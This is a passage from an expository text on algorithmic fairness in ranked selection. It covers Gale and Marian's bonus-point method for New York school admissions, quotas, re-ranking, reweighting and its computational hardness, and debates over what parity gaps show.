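With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, low-income applicants would appear to be 24% of the intake and 31% of the pool, a disparity of −0.07. Dividing by t − f = 0.7 recovers the true disparity of −0.10. This correction works only if the error rates are the same among the selected as in the pool, which is often doubtful. Low-income applicants who get in may live in richer districts, where a method based on addresses misses them. If the method found only half of those admitted, the measured disparity would be −0.124, which exaggerates the gap instead of understating it.

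*Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* deals with this by estimating the error rates separately for each query, from labelled documents that the same search engine returns. On 97 queries over Wikipedia articles, counting predicted gender labels gave an average error of 0.068 in rKL, the divergence averaged over several cut-offs. The best corrected method reduced the error to 0.037. For geographic location, the error was 0.212 with counting and 0.132 with the best correction. These errors are large compared with the school's whole divergence of 0.026. When there were only two groups, such as female and everyone else, counting did nearly as well as the correction.

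US lenders and health insurers commonly infer race from surname and address with a method called BISG. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that BISG estimates the make-up of a whole population quite accurately, so it introduces relatively little bias into disparity estimates. The bias can be substantial when the average predicted probability of belonging to a group differs from the group's true share, and it also depends on whether errors in group labels are correlated with errors in the model under audit.

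Using inferred labels to repair a ranking is riskier than using them to measure one. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) gave LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm labels with the error rates of five inference tools, which tended to label members of minorities as white. The re-ranked lists were often much closer to the original unfair list than to the list produced with true labels. In some cases, re-ranking disadvantaged a group that the original ranking had not. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels for re-ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

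Some labels have no true value to recover. In the fashion study, photographs of the same model fell into three skin-tone categories because lighting, shadow and make-up changed the measured colour. Khaziev and colleagues therefore interpret the categories as the tone visible in a picture rather than a property of the person.

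## Correcting a ranking to close the gap

A school that has measured a disparity of −0.10 can use that number to change its ranking. Gale and Marian do this with *bonus points*, which the school adds to the scores of a protected group's members before ranking applicants. An applicant's new score is the old score plus, for each fairness attribute, the bonus times the applicant's value on that attribute. Members get the whole bonus for a yes/no attribute, while the bonus for a numeric attribute scales with its value, so a 12-point bonus for economic need adds 7.2 points to the score of a student whose school has 60% of its pupils in need.

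Bonuses add up, so a low-income English learner gets both bonuses. Gale and Marian don't allow negative bonuses, because families could see them as penalties. On a risk list, where a low score is better, they reverse the sign. A school can publish its bonus points before applications open. If it also publishes past cut-offs, applicants can estimate their chances.

In the running example, a bonus for low-income applicants doesn't change who is selected until it lifts the best rejected low-income applicant above the weakest selected applicant from the other group. One applicant then replaces the other, and the disparity moves from −0.10 to −0.09, where it stays until the bonus is large enough to cause another exchange. Standard optimisation methods follow a slope, but here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Trying every combination of bonuses for several attributes would be slow, because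 each trial requires ranking the whole pool again.

### The algorithm, step by step

Gale and Marian's Disparity Compensation Algorithm uses the disparity itself in place of a slope. If a group is short of places, its bonus goes up, and if it has too many, its bonus comes down. In the New York tests the steps were:

1. Start each bonus at a random value.
2. Draw 500 students at random.
3. Add the current bonuses to their scores, rank the 500 and select the top 5%.
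4. Compute the disparity vector of this selection against the sample.
5. Multiply the vector by a step size and subtract the result from the bonuses. Reset any negative bonus to zero.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh samples, 100 times with a step size of 1 and 100 times with 0.1.
7. Refine the bonuses with 100 rounds of Adam, a common method that adapts the step size for each bonus separately. Average the bonuses over those rounds and round them to the nearest half point.

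With a step size of 0.2, for instance, a disparity of −0.10 adds 0.02 points to the low-income bonus in one round.

Sampling makes the method fast, because the running time depends on the size of the sample, not the pool. It also makes each round noisy. Gale and Marian's rule of thumb is that a sample should contain about 30 selected students, which at 5% means a sample of 600. They use 500, which gives only 25 selected students. If low-income students are 70% of the pool, chance alone typically moves their share of 25 places by about nine percentage points, so a single round is unreliable and the averaging at the end matters.

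Gale and Marian call the sample disparity an "unbiased, low-error" estimate of the true one and cite the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes what happens as samples get large and doesn't show that an estimate is unbiased. The average of the whole sample is unbiased at any size, but the average of the selected students is only approximately unbiased, because the sample's cut-off seldom falls exactly at the pool's top 5%. With 500 students it usually falls somewhere between the top 4% and the top 6%, and the disparities at those cut-offs need not average out to the disparity at 5%. This bias should be much smaller than the noise here. A school that selects the top 0.5%, though, would need a sample of 6,000 students to include 30 selected ones.

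The algorithm can raise a small group's bonus only slowly. A disparity can't fall below −p, so 100 rounds with a step size of 1 can add only about 100 × p points, or 2 points for the wheelchair users, who are 2% of the pool. The Adam rounds may partly compensate, since they adjust to the small size of the gaps, but anyone using the algorithm for a rare group should check that the group's bonus has stopped rising.

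### Why the steps go the right way

Gale and Marian justify the direction of the steps with a theorem about swaps. Under the theorem, if swapping a rejected applicant with a selected one would shorten the disparity vector, the next step gives the rejected applicant more points than the selected one.

The proof is short. Write D for the disparity vector, and F_out and F_in for the attribute values of the rejected and the selected applicant. The exchange changes the average of the k selected applicants by (F_out − F_in)/k, so the squared length becomes

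|D|² + (2/k) · D·(F_out − F_in) + (1/k²) · |F_out − F_in|²

where the dot means multiplying the vectors attribute by attribute and adding up. The last term is never negative, so the length can shrink only if D·(F_out − F_in) is negative. Now a step of size L changes an applicant's score by −L times D·F. The rejected applicant therefore gains −L · D·(F_out − F_in) more than the selected one, which is positive.

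In the running example, D is −0.10, the rejected applicant has a value of 1, and the selected applicant has a value of 0. Replacing the selected applicant with the rejected one changes the squared length from 0.0100 to 0.0100 − 0.0020 + 0.0001 = 0.0081, which is 0.09 squared, as expected.

The proof uses the whole pool instead of samples and ignores the rule that resets negative bonuses to zero. That rule can matter for girls, who are over-represented by about 0.12 under New York's formulas. Exchanging a girl for a boy would shorten the vector, but if the girls' bonus is already zero, the step can't lower it, and the two applicants' relative scores stay the same. A school that wanted to correct this would have to make "boy" the attribute that earns a bonus.

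The theorem also covers only one step and one pair of people, so it doesn't show that the bonuses end up at the smallest possible disparity. Gale and Marian assume that moving a bonus against its own disparity always improves the outcome, as long as the move doesn't overshoot. This assumption can fail when groups overlap. If most members of an under-represented group also belong to an over-represented one, giving points to the first group makes the second even more over-represented. The case for the algorithm therefore rests mainly on its results.

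### What the points did in New York

Gale and Marian set the bonuses using data from the 2016–17 students and tested them on the 2017–18 students. The table shows the disparities that remained when the formula selected the top 5%.

| | Low-income | English learner | Economic need | Special education | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus points | 1 | 11.5 | 12 | 12 | |
| Disparity left, 2016–17 | −0.018 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.014 | 0.023 |
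| Disparity left, 2017–18 | −0.010 | −0.017 | 0.005 | −0.028 | 0.034 |

Without the points, the length in 2017–18 was 0.37, so the points removed about nine-tenths of it for students the algorithm had never processed. If the top 5% is about 4,000 students, the largest remaining gap, in special education, is about 110 places, down from about 760.

The refinement rounds helped, though less than Gale and Marian suggest. They describe a threefold improvement, which is right for the year they tuned on, where the length fell from 0.073 to 0.023. On the following year it fell from 0.060 to 0.034. Without refinement, the bonuses were 2, 11, 11 and 14 points and left low-income students over-represented by five percentage points.

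Low-income students get only 1 point for their own status, while economic need adds up to 12 points in proportion to the share of pupils in need at a student's school. A low-income child at a school with 20% of its pupils in need gets 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 points, while a better-off child at a school with 90% in need gets 10.8. The list therefore reaches parity on low income largely through points that many better-off children also receive. If a city published these points, some families might choose schools partly to get them.

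To measure how much the points disturb the original ranking, Gale and Marian use *nDCG*, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. The unnormalised version is

DCG = Σ w_i / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k

where w_i is the original score of the student who is now at rank i. Dividing by the same sum for the original ranking gives nDCG, which is 1 if nothing changed. The bonuses gave 0.957 for the top 5%. So the original scores of the selected students, averaged with more weight on the top ranks, are 4.3% lower than they could have been. If that average had been 95, it would now be about 91.

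nDCG is a lenient measure when scores are bunched together. Replacing every selected student with somebody who scored 10% lower would still give 0.90. It also treats the original score as the right measure of merit, which is exactly what people who suspect a biased test dispute.

A school unwilling to accept the full loss can scale the bonuses down. Disparity falls almost linearly as the bonuses grow, and awarding half the points removed about half the disparity.

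Gale and Marian also ran the algorithm with a version of the impact ratio in place of the disparity, leaving out the economic need index and averaging over many cut-offs. The bonuses were 14 points for special education, 5.5 for low income and 12.5 for English learners, against 14, 5 and 11.5 with the disparity. Both measures reach parity at the same point, so when the bonuses can close all the gaps at once, the choice of measure hardly affects them. The run with the ratio took 164 seconds, against 64 with the disparity.

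### Where one set of points falls short

As the earlier comparison of cut-offs showed, bonus points chosen to close the gap at the top 5% work less well elsewhere on the list. A bonus raises all of a group's scores by the same amount, so it can close the gap everywhere only if the groups' score distributions differ by a constant shift. For example, if the scores form two bell curves of the same width, 0.2 standard deviations apart, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations closes the gap at every cut-off.

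If the lower group's scores are also 20% more spread out, no single bonus gives parity at every selection size. The groups are at parity in the top 16% with no bonus, while a selection of the top half needs a bonus of 0.2. Using that bonus to select the top 5% would raise the lower group's share from 56% to 65%, further from the 50% that parity requires.

Coarse scores also limit how precisely bonus points can close the gap. Gale and Marian applied the method to the COMPAS scores of 7,214 Florida defendants, with race as the attribute. The points reduced the disparity substantially, but the jumps from one score to the next remained. Because the scores are whole numbers, half a point separates one group's defendants with a 6 from everyone else with a 6 but doesn't move them past anyone with a 5, so every bonus between 0 and 1 has the same effect. Each score has about 700 defendants on average,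 so a bonus that passes a whole number can move hundreds of people at once.

Bonus points can overshoot parity when nobody calibrates them. Paris gives bonus points to disadvantaged students applying to its high schools, and Gale and Marian credit the system with improving the social mix, but policymakers chose the point values somewhat arbitrarily. Citing a 2016 study by Fack and Grenet, Gale and Marian describe one high school whose intake was 83% low-income, against a parity goal of 40%. That disparity of +0.43 is larger than any single gap in the New York data.

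A large enough bonus gives the group that receives it absolute priority. If the low-income bonus in the running example exceeded the difference between the highest and lowest scores, all 100 places would go to low-income applicants.

Calibrating bonus points on one pool of students doesn't ensure that they will work in another, and Gale and Marian's main results use the whole city. When they recalculated the points for a single district of 2,500 students, special education students needed 5 points, compared with 12 to 14 citywide. Using the citywide points would have badly over-corrected the ranking in that district. A school system that adopts bonus points would do better to simulate each school's intake, or at least each district's, before publishing the points.

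### Reserved seats

When Gale and Marian wrote, New York relied mostly on reserving seats for low-income students. With one group and one list, a quota and a bonus can produce the same intake. Suppose a school reserves 30 of its 100 places for low-income applicants, and the last low-income applicant admitted has a lower score than the last of the other applicants admitted. Giving every low-income applicant a bonus equal to the difference selects the same 100 people.

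A quota and a bonus give different results when next year's applicants are different. A quota fixes the number of places and lets the difference in scores vary, and a bonus does the reverse. A school needs the quota if it must guarantee 30 places, and the bonus if it wants to tell families in advance how much a disadvantage counts for.

Under a quota, the order in which a school fills its seats changes the disparity. If it fills the 30 reserved seats first, they go to the best 30 low-income applicants, the other 70 go to everybody else, and the disparity is zero. If it fills the 70 open seats first, some go to low-income applicants who would have got in without the quota. If there are 12 of them, the 30 reserved seats bring the low-income total to 42, and the disparity is +0.12.

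Overlapping groups also create the counting problem described earlier. Gale and Marian simulated one quota shared by all the disadvantaged groups, which they describe as common practice in systems like New York's. The quota reduced the disparity, but by less than bonus points did.

### Re-ranking the list

Other methods leave the scores alone and reorder the list afterwards. Geyik and colleagues built one for recruiters' searches on LinkedIn. It fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring remaining candidate at each rank unless that would leave a group with fewer members than its target share times the rank, rounded down. In that case it chooses the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group.

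With a 30% target, the LinkedIn rule requires the first member by rank 4, the second by rank 7, the third by rank 10 and all 30 by rank 100. FA\*IR's uncorrected table requires the first three only by ranks 7, 12 and 16, because it allows shortfalls that chance could explain. In an online test, Geyik and colleagues found that re-ranking nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, without affecting the company's business metrics.

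Gale and Marian compared their bonus points with the multi-group version of FA\*IR on the district of 2,500 students.

| | Low-income | English learner | Special education | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | −0.262 | −0.036 | −0.179 | 0.320 |
| Bonus points (2, 9 and 5) | 0.009 | −0.011 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Multi-group FA\*IR | −0.084 | −0.036 | −0.052 | 0.105 |

The reported length for the bonus points is 0.007, but the three disparities in the same table give 0.014. The bonus points still do much better than FA\*IR. The comparison was not quite even, though, because FA\*IR allows some shortfall and had only three combinations of attributes to protect. English learners gained nothing from FA\*IR, probably because there were too few of them to get their own minimum.

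A second competing method, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi's greedy algorithm, did better. At each step it chooses the placement that adds most to the quality of the ranking without exceeding a maximum for any group. Gale and Marian set those maximums to match the disparity that their bonus points had reached, and the two methods produced rankings of very similar quality. Both took about 30 seconds to select 5% of the students, but the greedy algorithm took about 30 minutes to select 30%. It also has to run again on every new list, whereas a school can reuse its bonus points.

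### Changing the weights instead

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fair Top-k Query on Alpha-Fairness*, object that re-ranking can place a candidate above someone who is better on every criterion. Bonus points can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues instead change the weights in the scoring formula, so that the same formula applies to everyone and computing a score doesn't require knowing the applicant's group.

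In one example, nine people apply for seven college places. A formula that gives 0.1 of the weight to an English test (TOEFL), 0.1 to a graduate admission test (GRE) and 0.8 to average grades selects one of the three women and two of the four African-American applicants. The disparity, which is a group's share of the places minus its share of the applicants, is −0.19 for women and −0.16 for African-Americans. Changing the weights to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 selects all three women and all four African-Americans. The disparities become +0.10 and +0.13, which are closer to parity, but both groups are now overrepresented.

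Their measure, *α-fairness*, is similar to the length of the disparity vector. It subtracts a tolerance α from the size of each group's gap, sets negative results to zero, and combines the results into a length. It then rescales that length to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts it from 1, so a perfect score is 1. The choice of α needs care, because with α at 0.2 the original formula in the example would already score 1.

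The search checks every set of seven that some choice of weights can produce, keeps the fairest, and returns the weights nearest to the originals. With α at 0.1, Liu and colleagues report weights of 0.33, 0.51 and 0.16, which select two women and three African-Americans. These weights seem to apply to measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and weights mean little unless the formula also states the scale. On the raw scores in the example, the reported weights would bring in the third woman, and shifting 0.04 of the weight from grades to the GRE is enough to get the intended seven.

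As Cai (2025) points out in *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, a search limited to weights near the originals can fail to find any that close the gap, and the admissions officer then has to decide whether the principle behind the original weights is worth keeping.

Reweighting can do little for a group that trails on every measure. Evidence from New York suggests this, since Black and Latino students remained far from parity in the top tier after New York dropped state tests. Bonus points, however, can always bring a single group up to parity if the bonus is large enough.

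Cai's argument for reweighting is partly legal. Adjusting results after scoring means applying different criteria to different groups, and Cai cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* as a warning. In that US Supreme Court case, a city had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. Searching for new weights after seeing who was selected might invite a similar complaint, even if the new formula doesn't use race.

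In the 2026 paper on several groups, Cai adds a second way to choose among fair formulas. The school can pick the formula whose selection loses the least total score under the original formula, rather than the one with weights closest to the originals. In a small example with two places, the total falls from 1.45 to 1.425, a loss of 1.7%. This measure resembles nDCG without the extra weight on top ranks.

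### How hard is the search for fair weights?

Finding fair weights can be slow because the number of possible selections grows quickly with the number of applicants and measures. Cai's 2025 paper proves limits on how fast any algorithm can be, assuming conjectures that were standard at the time. Some of those conjectures were disproved in October 2026.

The main limit applies to one protected group and a score with at least three measures. It relies on the 3SUM hypothesis, that deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero takes roughly n² steps. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether three of n points lie on a line is at least as hard as 3SUM. To apply this to admissions, Cai turns each point into two candidates with opposite scores and adds one protected candidate who scores zero whatever the weights. The protected candidate can get a place only if some weights also give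 zero to both candidates for at least three points, which happens exactly when those three points lie on a line. A much faster search for fair weights would therefore find three points on a line much faster, and so solve 3SUM much faster.

Alman and Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps, which refutes the 3SUM hypothesis and removes the basis for Cai's near-quadratic limit. This does not directly give a faster admissions algorithm, because Cai's argument shows only that a faster algorithm for fair weights would give a faster one for 3SUM, not the reverse. The saving for 3SUM is also tiny so far. For 80,000 students, n^1.9992 is less than 1% below n². Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, notes that many geometric problems once considered as hard as 3SUM are open again.

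Two of Cai's other results don't depend on 3SUM. Algorithms restricted to a certain kind of comparison need on the order of n^(d−1) steps when the score combines d measures, for any fixed d of three or more, and the problem is NP-hard when the number of measures has no limit. Cai also proves that the worst case is no easier when the ranking only has to come within a few places of exact parity.

With several protected groups, the difficulty comes from ties. Cai counts a set of weights as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets every target. A school that relies on this has to choose deliberately among the tied applicants, since a lottery could miss the targets. Cai proves that this choice can be NP-hard using a case where all the applicants tie and the school needs at least one member of each of many groups. Finding the smallest intake that achieves this is the set cover problem,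 which is NP-hard.

The 2026 paper also gives a limit for a small number of places. If there are two places, all applicants tie, and no group may take more than one place, the school needs two applicants with no group in common. This is essentially the orthogonal vectors problem, and the conjecture is that no algorithm is much faster than checking all n² pairs. For k places, the corresponding figure is about n^k combinations. Cai's limit applies when the number of groups grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of applicants.

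The evidence for that conjecture has weakened. It follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long logic puzzles take to solve, but in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore the strong version too. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Fischer's refutation of the hyperclique hypothesis removed another argument, for a version of the conjecture with more attributes. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, states that the orthogonal vectors conjecture remains open and proves a version of it for one restricted kind of circuit. Cai's limit for small k still holds if the conjecture does.

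These limits hardly matter for most schools. When there are few protected groups and few places, Cai's method checks a given set of weights in time proportional to the number of applicants, even when applicants tie.

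## What a parity gap shows about fairness

A school that adds bonus points until its disparity reaches zero has already decided that the disparity is unfair. The measurement does not establish this. In the running example, low-income applicants have ten fewer places than their share of the pool would give them. Concluding that the school treated them unfairly takes four more claims:

- The 1,000 applicants are the right group to compare the intake with.
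- Family income should not affect who gets a place.
- No difference in merit between the groups justifies the shortfall.
- Fairness depends on the make-up of the list, not on how the school treated each applicant.

Someone could accept the arithmetic and still reject any of these.

### Who belongs in the pool?

Suppose that 125 of the 280 rejected low-income applicants had expected a rejection and never applied. The pool would shrink to 875, and 175 of them (20%) would be low-income. The same 100 students, 20 of them low-income, would get in, and the disparity would be zero. Something similar probably happens in hiring. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, cite evidence that women hold back from applying for jobs more than similarly qualified men do.

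Outreach can widen the disparity. If the school persuaded 100 more low-income children to apply and admitted none of them, the group's share of the pool would rise to 36% and the disparity would grow to −0.16. A school whose reputation deters low-income children from applying can therefore have a smaller disparity than one that encourages everyone to apply.

An earlier filter can also hide a gap. Suppose software picks 400 of the 1,000 applicants for interview, 60 of them low-income, and the interviewers then choose 100, 20 of them low-income. The interviewers' choices have a disparity of +0.05 relative to the 400 people they interviewed, so they seem to favour low-income applicants. The software's choices have a disparity of −0.15, which an audit of the interviews alone would miss.

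Yu and Saint-Jacques, who studied LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms while working there, argue for a narrow measure that captures only the bias the algorithm adds, because different sources of bias need different remedies. Correcting an algorithm's scores won't make a hesitant job seeker apply, but a message that she is in the top 10% of applicants might. This is a good reason to measure each stage separately, but a weaker reason to publish results for only one, since a school or employer usually has some influence over who applies.

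### Should the attribute matter?

The claim that income should not affect selection can mean that the school must not look at income, or that the results should not vary with income. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call a rule of the first kind "anti-classification". New York's admission formulas don't use income, yet they still produce a large gap. Bonus points close the gap by taking income into account, which breaks the rule.

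Ignoring an attribute such as sex can be unfair. In the Florida data, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who treated equal scores alike would jail some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016.

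Few people would want courts to detain men and women at equal rates, so a gap between the sexes on a detention list is weak evidence of unfairness. A parity check makes sense only for an attribute that should not affect selection, and each attribute needs its own argument for why it should not. The argument is easy for income in school admissions, since hardly anyone thinks poverty should count against a child. It is harder to settle whether schools should count the lower marks that often come with poverty.

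### Do the scores measure merit?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker cares about from the data that stand in for them. A college may want students with grit, for example, but all it has is a questionnaire about grit. Nobody can observe how well the data match the qualities, so any fairness rule rests on an assumption about the match. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

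- *What you see is what you get*: the scores compare people about correctly, including people from different groups.
- *We're all equal*: the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, so a group difference in scores comes from the way the scores are made. In support, Friedler and colleagues cite research that the verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admission test, work differently for African-American students.

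Assuming that the scores are accurate justifies a different fairness rule from assuming that the groups are equal. If the scores are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar scores similarly, although no yes/no decision can do this perfectly, because some nearly identical applicants will always fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the groups are equal, parity in the results guarantees that the process does not discriminate between them.

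Enforcing parity can overcorrect when a formula underrates low-income applicants and the groups also differ in preparation. Suppose a school admits 100 applicants. Parity requires 30 of them to be low-income, the school's formula admits 20, and a perfect measure of preparation would admit 25. Five of the ten missing low-income applicants are then due to the formula's error and five to a real difference in preparation, so enforcing parity would turn away five better-prepared applicants.

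*We're all equal* also has a moral reading, in which the school should treat the groups as equal even if they differ, because the difference comes from things outside a child's control, such as the quality of the local primary school. Evidence about preparation cannot refute this reading, because the reading concerns who should bear the burden of past disadvantage. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, a theorist of equal opportunity, who holds people responsible for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. The dispute is then about the age at which society should stop compensating for those circumstances. By that reasoning, the case for parity is stronger for a school choosing among 13-year-olds than for a hospital choosing a surgeon.

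*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces much of the disagreement between supporters of group parity and supporters of equal treatment for similar individuals to different assumptions about how far the scores reflect injustice. This seems right for admissions, where the two sides mostly disagree about what a mark of 94 means when it comes from a poor school.

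### Comparing people with equal claims

*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on some legitimate factor. In the earlier example with a minimum grade, 120 low-income applicants and 480 others met the minimum. The school admits a sixth of the qualified applicants in each group, so it satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly.

Whether this clears the school of unfairness depends on why so few low-income children met the minimum. If they had worse teaching, conditioning on the minimum only hides that disadvantage from the audit. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the extreme case of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lender discriminates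 by neighbourhood. Leaving out a relevant factor can also mislead the analyst. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) points out that comparisons of decision rates usually assume that the analyst has every relevant variable, which is seldom true.

Whether parity is fair also depends on what selection is worth to people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that conditional parity follows from an egalitarian principle when benefits do not depend on group membership and selection is worth the same to someone who would go on to succeed as to someone who would fail. A job interview roughly meets these conditions, but a loan does not, because a borrower who defaults pays fees and loses access to credit. A place at a demanding school is somewhere in between, since a student who can't keep up may gain little from it. On this argument, parity is a better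 standard for interview shortlists than for lending.

Fairness measures can also account for merit through later outcomes. *Error-rate parity* requires that people who would have succeeded have the same chance of selection in every group, and likewise for people who would have failed. *FARE* (Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner, 2019) adapts the idea to rankings by counting pairs of items that a list puts in the wrong order. Suppose the true order of four colleges is 1, 2, 3, 4, a published ranking gives 1, 4, 2, 3, and colleges 2 and 4 belong to one group and 1 and 3 to another. Four pairs contain a college from each group. The ranking wrongly favours the first group in one of them, by placing 4 above 3, so that group's error is 1/4. The calculation needs a true ranking, and *FARE* acknowledges that a truly fair one may not exist.

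### Why the criteria conflict

The COMPAS dispute turned on two measures that rarely agree. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an identity that holds for any group:

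false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The base rate is the share of the group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged.

In the Florida data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If 65% of flagged defendants in both groups reoffended and the tool flagged 65% of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white ones. Equalising those rates would require making the tool less precise, or worse at finding reoffenders, for one group than for the other.

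Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration*: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend.
- *Balance for reoffenders*: reoffenders have the same average score in each group.
- *Balance for non-reoffenders*: non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group.

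All three can hold at the same time only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If they hold approximately, the data must be close to one of those cases.

Statistical parity conflicts with calibration even more directly. A group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so groups can have equal average scores only if their base rates are equal. Even a tool that predicted perfectly would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones.

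These theorems assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Under *we're all equal*, the true base rates are the same, so the conflict disappears, at least between the ideal versions of the criteria. Corbett-Davies and Goel also find the results less troubling, because they think most of the conflicting criteria are poor measures of fairness.

### Parity with unfair treatment

Dwork and colleagues describe three cases in which a selection satisfies parity and is still unfair to individuals.

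A selection can satisfy statistical parity and still have reduced utility. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way round. An organisation unaware of this looks for talent among finance graduates and hires from both groups in proportion to their size. It gets the less talented people from the community and the most talented from the rest of the population.

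In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure can justify excluding the group later. Dwork and colleagues report a milder version in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take little care to invite the best ones.

In subset targeting, an advertiser shows an advert equally often to both groups, but picks members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of the other who almost certainly don't. Nearly all the customers then come from the first group.

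The school could reproduce the prophecy case by giving 30 places to low-income applicants by lottery and 70 to the applicants with the best marks among those who are not low-income. Its disparity would be zero, but some of the 30 would probably struggle, and a later head teacher could cite their results as proof that the policy had failed. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls parity particularly easy to game in this way.

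One reply is to require the best selection that satisfies parity, not just any that does. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that this removes careless or malicious choices within a group. Gale and Marian's bonus points have a similar effect, because low-income applicants who are alike on the other fairness attributes all get the same bonus and so keep their order relative to each other. The reply fails in the engineering case, where the score itself ranks members of one group badly. It also offers little protection against subset targeting, because detecting that requires checks on smaller groups.

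Another reply, in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), is to require a selection that satisfies parity to satisfy individual fairness too. Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness as giving similar people similar chances. This requires an agreed measure of how similar any two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and they admit that finding one is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

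Individual fairness is not enough by itself either. In an example from the same paper, a lender advertises a loan on good terms to people with high credit scores and a loan on worse terms to people with low scores. Of 1,000 people, 100 belong to a minority. Low scores are held by 90 people in the minority and 90 of the other 900. If the lender replaces the low-score advert with a hostile message, everyone with a low score still gets the same treatment, but the lender drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everybody else. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring parity between the groups and similar treatment within each group, while relaxing the requirement of similar treatment across groups. They relate this to a rationale for affirmative action, that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group more than their scores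 suggest.

### The standard at the cut-off

People who suspect discrimination often mean that one group had to meet a higher standard. Group averages can't settle this, because the standard shows in how people near the cut-off are treated, and an average also includes everyone far above it. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

Yu and Saint-Jacques illustrate this with two equally large groups, O and X. An employer hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of doing the job well, and ends up with four people from O and twelve from X. Group O makes up half the pool but a quarter of those hired, a disparity of −0.25, although everyone faced the same standard. Those hired also succeed at different rates, 75% for O and 78% for X, because more of the X hires are far above the cut-off.

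Parity can also hold when the selection is unfair. In another of their examples, the employer's scores understate the ability of everyone in X by 20 percentage points, so members of X need a true chance of succeeding of 80% to get a job, while members of O need only 60%. The employer hires six people from each group, so parity holds, and 90% of the hires from each group succeed. Yet it rejects people from X who are as good as someone it hired from O.

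The remedy is to compare outcomes at the margin. In the biased example, the weakest person hired from O has a 60% chance of success and the weakest from X has 80%, so people from X had to meet a higher standard. Yu and Saint-Jacques applied this test to an old version of a LinkedIn tool that notifies members about new jobs. Among members whose scores were just high enough for a notification, men did better than women with similar scores, so the tool was underrating men. In a simulation, correcting this raised the tool's overall success measure by almost 1% with the same number of notifications. A version of LinkedIn's tool for suggesting new contacts underrated women.

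The problem also occurs in real data. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that average success rates could be misleading. They developed a test that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together.

Tests at the margin need data on outcomes, and that data can be biased. LinkedIn's job tool counts an application as more successful if a recruiter responds to it. If recruiters ignore women, women will look less successful in the data, and a tool that learns from it will pass the test. Yu and Saint-Jacques treat this as human bias, to be measured and corrected separately. A school has another problem, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done.

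Causal methods trace how an attribute affects the result. Gale and Marian mention one approach in which the user specifies which attributes may influence the outcome. In the running example, poverty might lower an applicant's score through weaker teaching or through days missed to look after a younger child. Suppose the school recalculated its ranking without attendance points and found 24 low-income applicants in the top 100. Attendance would then account for four of the ten missing places, and the school could decide whether to keep counting attendance.

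Measuring the parity gap takes only the formula. Estimating how much of the difference in marks comes from poor teaching requires a model of how poverty affects learning, and we cannot test such a model with the list of applicants. Causal work on rankings was rare when Zehlike and colleagues wrote their survey, which includes one causal framework and otherwise covers measures of association.

### Why check parity anyway?

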